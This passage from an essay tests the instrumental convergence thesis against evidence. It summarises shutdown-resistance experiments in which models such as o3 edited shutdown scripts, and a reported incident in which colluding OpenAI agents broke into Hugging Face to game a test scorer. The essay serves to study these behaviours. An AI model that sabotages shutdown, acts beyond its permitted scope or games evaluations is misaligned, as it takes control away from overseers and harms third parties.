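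The critic then went further and said that an AI that doesn't seek power in some form won't be powerful enough for what its makers want. On its own, this claim would turn any failure to seek power into proof of weakness, as in Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron. The critic partly avoided the problem by allowing that someone might build a capable system without the tendency, but predicting that someone else could easily build a stronger one with it. That prediction could turn out to be false, but it also means that no well-behaved system is ever powerful enough to count as a counterexample, because a stronger one could always follow.

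Another participant described an AI that writes software. It might see that taking over the world would improve its chance of finishing a program and still just write the program, because its training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. The critic replied that such systems might be possible, and that present training methods might even keep producing them for a while, but that neither possibility would change the critic's position. The critic thought the important lesson was how effective it generally is to choose actions by their consequences.

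This answer is candid, but if facts about how people train AI systems are irrelevant to the claim, nobody can use the claim to predict what the next system will do.

A defender who wants to make predictions needs a measure of capability that doesn't mention power-seeking, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, and must say how behaviour will change as capability increases. In a different debate, about shutdown experiments, one participant predicted that reasoning about instrumental goals will influence models more strongly as developers train them on longer tasks. It would count against this prediction if models able to finish week-long projects were no more likely than earlier ones to resist interruption or acquire access that nobody gave them, provided developers had not trained the newer models harder against such behaviour. That result would also make the thesis about still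 more powerful agents less credible.

Someone who says that present models are too weak for their behaviour to refute the thesis can't then treat a present model's bad behaviour as confirmation of it.

### Models that disabled the off-switch

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models a chance to act, which Thorstad's conversation did not. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down, and the model could change the shutdown script.

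OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes prevented it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted shutdown, with or without the instruction.

A sceptic who says that present models never resist shutdown is therefore wrong, as is anyone who says that they all do. All these models could do simple maths, so the difference probably has more to do with how their developers trained them than with whether they could see that shutdown would interrupt the task.

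Some people objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model can't both finish its problems and let the computer shut down. Schlatter and colleagues tried several clearer versions, which reduced the resistance but didn't end it. They told codex-mini, an OpenAI programming model, to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and it still prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs. They also moved the instruction into the developer prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to rank above a user's requests. The models then sabotaged the shutdown more often, and the researchers don't know why.

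Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model asked for its third problem, it learned that its next request would shut the machine down and that it would then be unable to submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately, so a run failed if the model first tried to save its work. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

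| What the researchers told Gemini, or changed | Runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not try to avoid shutdown in any of 500 runs. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained shutdown avoidance better than a survival drive did.

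This explanation specifies a condition, and the behaviour changed when the researchers varied it. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even in the researchers' version of the test, Palisade's clear instructions were less effective than theirs, so small differences in wording matter a great deal. A commenter also doubted that the second instruction in the table was ambiguous, since a student told to take a maths quiz but to let anyone who asks have their pen wouldn't usually hide the pen.

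These results fit both sides of the argument about the coffee robot. Gemini always complied after it had submitted its answers, as LeCun would expect, but it usually tried something else first when shutdown would have stopped it from finishing the task, as Russell would expect. The results also fit the horizon assumption, since the model resisted only while it had something to gain.

### The survival drive that nobody needed

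Google DeepMind researchers deny only that the test provides strong evidence of models valuing self-preservation "as an end in itself". Their result therefore doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which treats survival as a means. A member of the Palisade team later agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said the team had never claimed otherwise. The original report supports that last point, because it presents a survival drive as one hypothesis among others and says nobody can be sure why the models behaved as they did.

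In the discussion of the Google DeepMind results, a researcher distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. A critic replied that the narrow kind had worried people all along. A model can resist shutdown without a permanent tendency to preserve itself if it works out in each new conversation that shutdown would get in its way.

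The critic is right about what the thesis means, since Russell's robot has no goal except delivering coffee. But the distinction still matters. A sentence in the instructions may be enough to make a model accept shutdown if its goals come from those instructions, but may not work if the model has a goal that persists from one conversation to the next. Another commenter suggested testing this by giving a model its goal through extra training instead of in writing, and expected it to resist shutdown even without conflicting instructions.

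The critic also guessed that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance, and that the instruction would have to mention shutdown specifically. The researcher agreed, but thought this was because the user's intent is unclear in such a strange situation. An experimenter could test the two explanations by telling the model that nobody needs the answers any more, without mentioning shutdown.

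A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' work had already tested another explanation. Developers often train reasoning models with an automatic checker that rewards correct answers, and the commenter suspected that the models were acting as if such a checker would score them. The commenter therefore rewrote the instructions to say that, after a shutdown notice, a model would earn points only for allowing the shutdown. With these instructions, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini did so once. Adding a warning that the model would never run again made almost no difference.

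This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models. It is weaker evidence for the imaginary checker, because the commenter had tuned the wording on two of the models and had also clarified other confusing parts of the task.

### Playing a part

Schlatter and colleagues considered whether models were imitating characters who try to escape death. When they told models that this was their only copy and they would "never run again", every model they tested resisted shutdown substantially more often. The models could have been concerned for their survival or playing a role. The researchers thought the models had probably realised that the situation was fictional.

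Role-play is too broad to serve as a general excuse, because one can describe almost anything a language model does as playing a character. The damage may still be real, as with the simulated swindler. The excuse would also apply to Thorstad's evidence, since he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence, so a sceptic who dismisses o3's sabotage as role-play must also dismiss GPT-4o's refusal.

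The role-play explanation is more useful when it yields a prediction, for example that a model will resist shutdown less if its instructions contain fewer hints of a life-or-death story. Schlatter and colleagues changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down". This reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models, so role-play may be part of the explanation for o3.

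Sceptics can also object that the tests are artificial. The researchers at Google DeepMind examined Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply. When there was no advance warning, the reasoning in 33 per cent of those runs raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, Gemini failed to comply in far fewer runs, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

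Artificial tests may hide some bad behaviour as well as cause some. Schlatter and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. If the artificiality of tests fully explained the bad behaviour, models should show less of it when they think a situation is real.

Defenders' version of this reply is that a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* raises this serious possibility. But explaining every good result this way makes the defenders' claim impossible to refute. Experimenters can instead vary how realistic a test is and check whether good behaviour disappears as models become more likely to treat the test as real.

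Palisade says that behavioural research so far has mostly produced "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something but not when or why it does so. It plans to vary prompts, environments and models more systematically. It also cites the shutdown results when asking for donations, so its claims should be checked as carefully as Amodei's. It matters how hard the researchers searched for the behaviour, because someone who tries enough prompts can probably get a model to do almost anything. A team member said online that they had found it on roughly their second attempt. In February 2026 Palisade reported similar resistance in a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced it but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

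Not all disturbing behaviour supports instrumental convergence. Fortune (2026) described University of California experiments in which models acted to preserve other models. One explanation is that the models had picked up human concern for others from their training data. The researchers also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves protecting the other model as a means to a further goal. A defender who counts these experiments as evidence for the thesis has to show how saving the second model would help the first achieve its goal.

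### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is harder to explain away than the maths problems because, although the test was artificial, the victim was a real company and nobody had designed the episode to see whether the agents would misbehave.

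Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

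The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early public accounts had described them as looking for answers to the test. The test required each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program, and its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the scorer into passing them. Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents also wanted solutions to specific tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

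A defender of instrumental convergence can read this as roughly what Omohundro predicted. Agents with different tasks acquired access, information and allies that nobody had given them, because these seemed useful. Ambiguous instructions are also a much less convincing excuse here, because the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents joined the attack even though they realised it was out of scope and unethical.

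The thesis is about agents that seek power as a means to something else, including a better score. A sceptic might object that the agents were only cheating on a test, not seeking power. If the sceptic counts only power sought for its own sake, the objection excludes every case the thesis is about. This is monster-barring, which is as much a mistake for critics of the thesis as for its defenders.

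The sceptic could more reasonably say that the attack falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the agents had a narrow aim. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs in its test. But the general decline in activity is poor evidence of restraint, because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably ended their runs.

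Some of the investigators' findings are hard for defenders to explain too. Several agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. Bostrom's thesis allows for an agent that gives up its own existence so that something else can pursue its goal. But an agent that wants only to pass its own test gains nothing by crashing so that an agent with a different test can pass. Some of the agents that took these risks had little of their budget left or thought they had already spoiled their own chances. They would have had less to lose, but that wouldn't give them a reason to make the sacrifice.

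Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told the team that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination. A defender could instead claim that each agent's real goal had always been the success of the group. Without independent evidence for this claim, it would be monster-adjustment, because the defender would be choosing the goal to fit the behaviour.

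OpenAI could investigate which features of the episode mattered by repeating the test with only solvable tasks, with agents that can't communicate, or with agents that haven't been trained to collaborate. The investigators think that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, so a sceptic who blames those tasks is offering a genuine explanation. That explanation would limit the worry but not remove it, since people outside laboratories also assign impossible tasks.

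The investigators could not run these experiments themselves because they had no access to the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. That model was behind most or all of the remaining agents, and the investigators warn that it may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

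The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face incident was not isolated, but a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents had similar opportunities and behaved well. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. With that access, they could start to find out which of the rival explanations is right.
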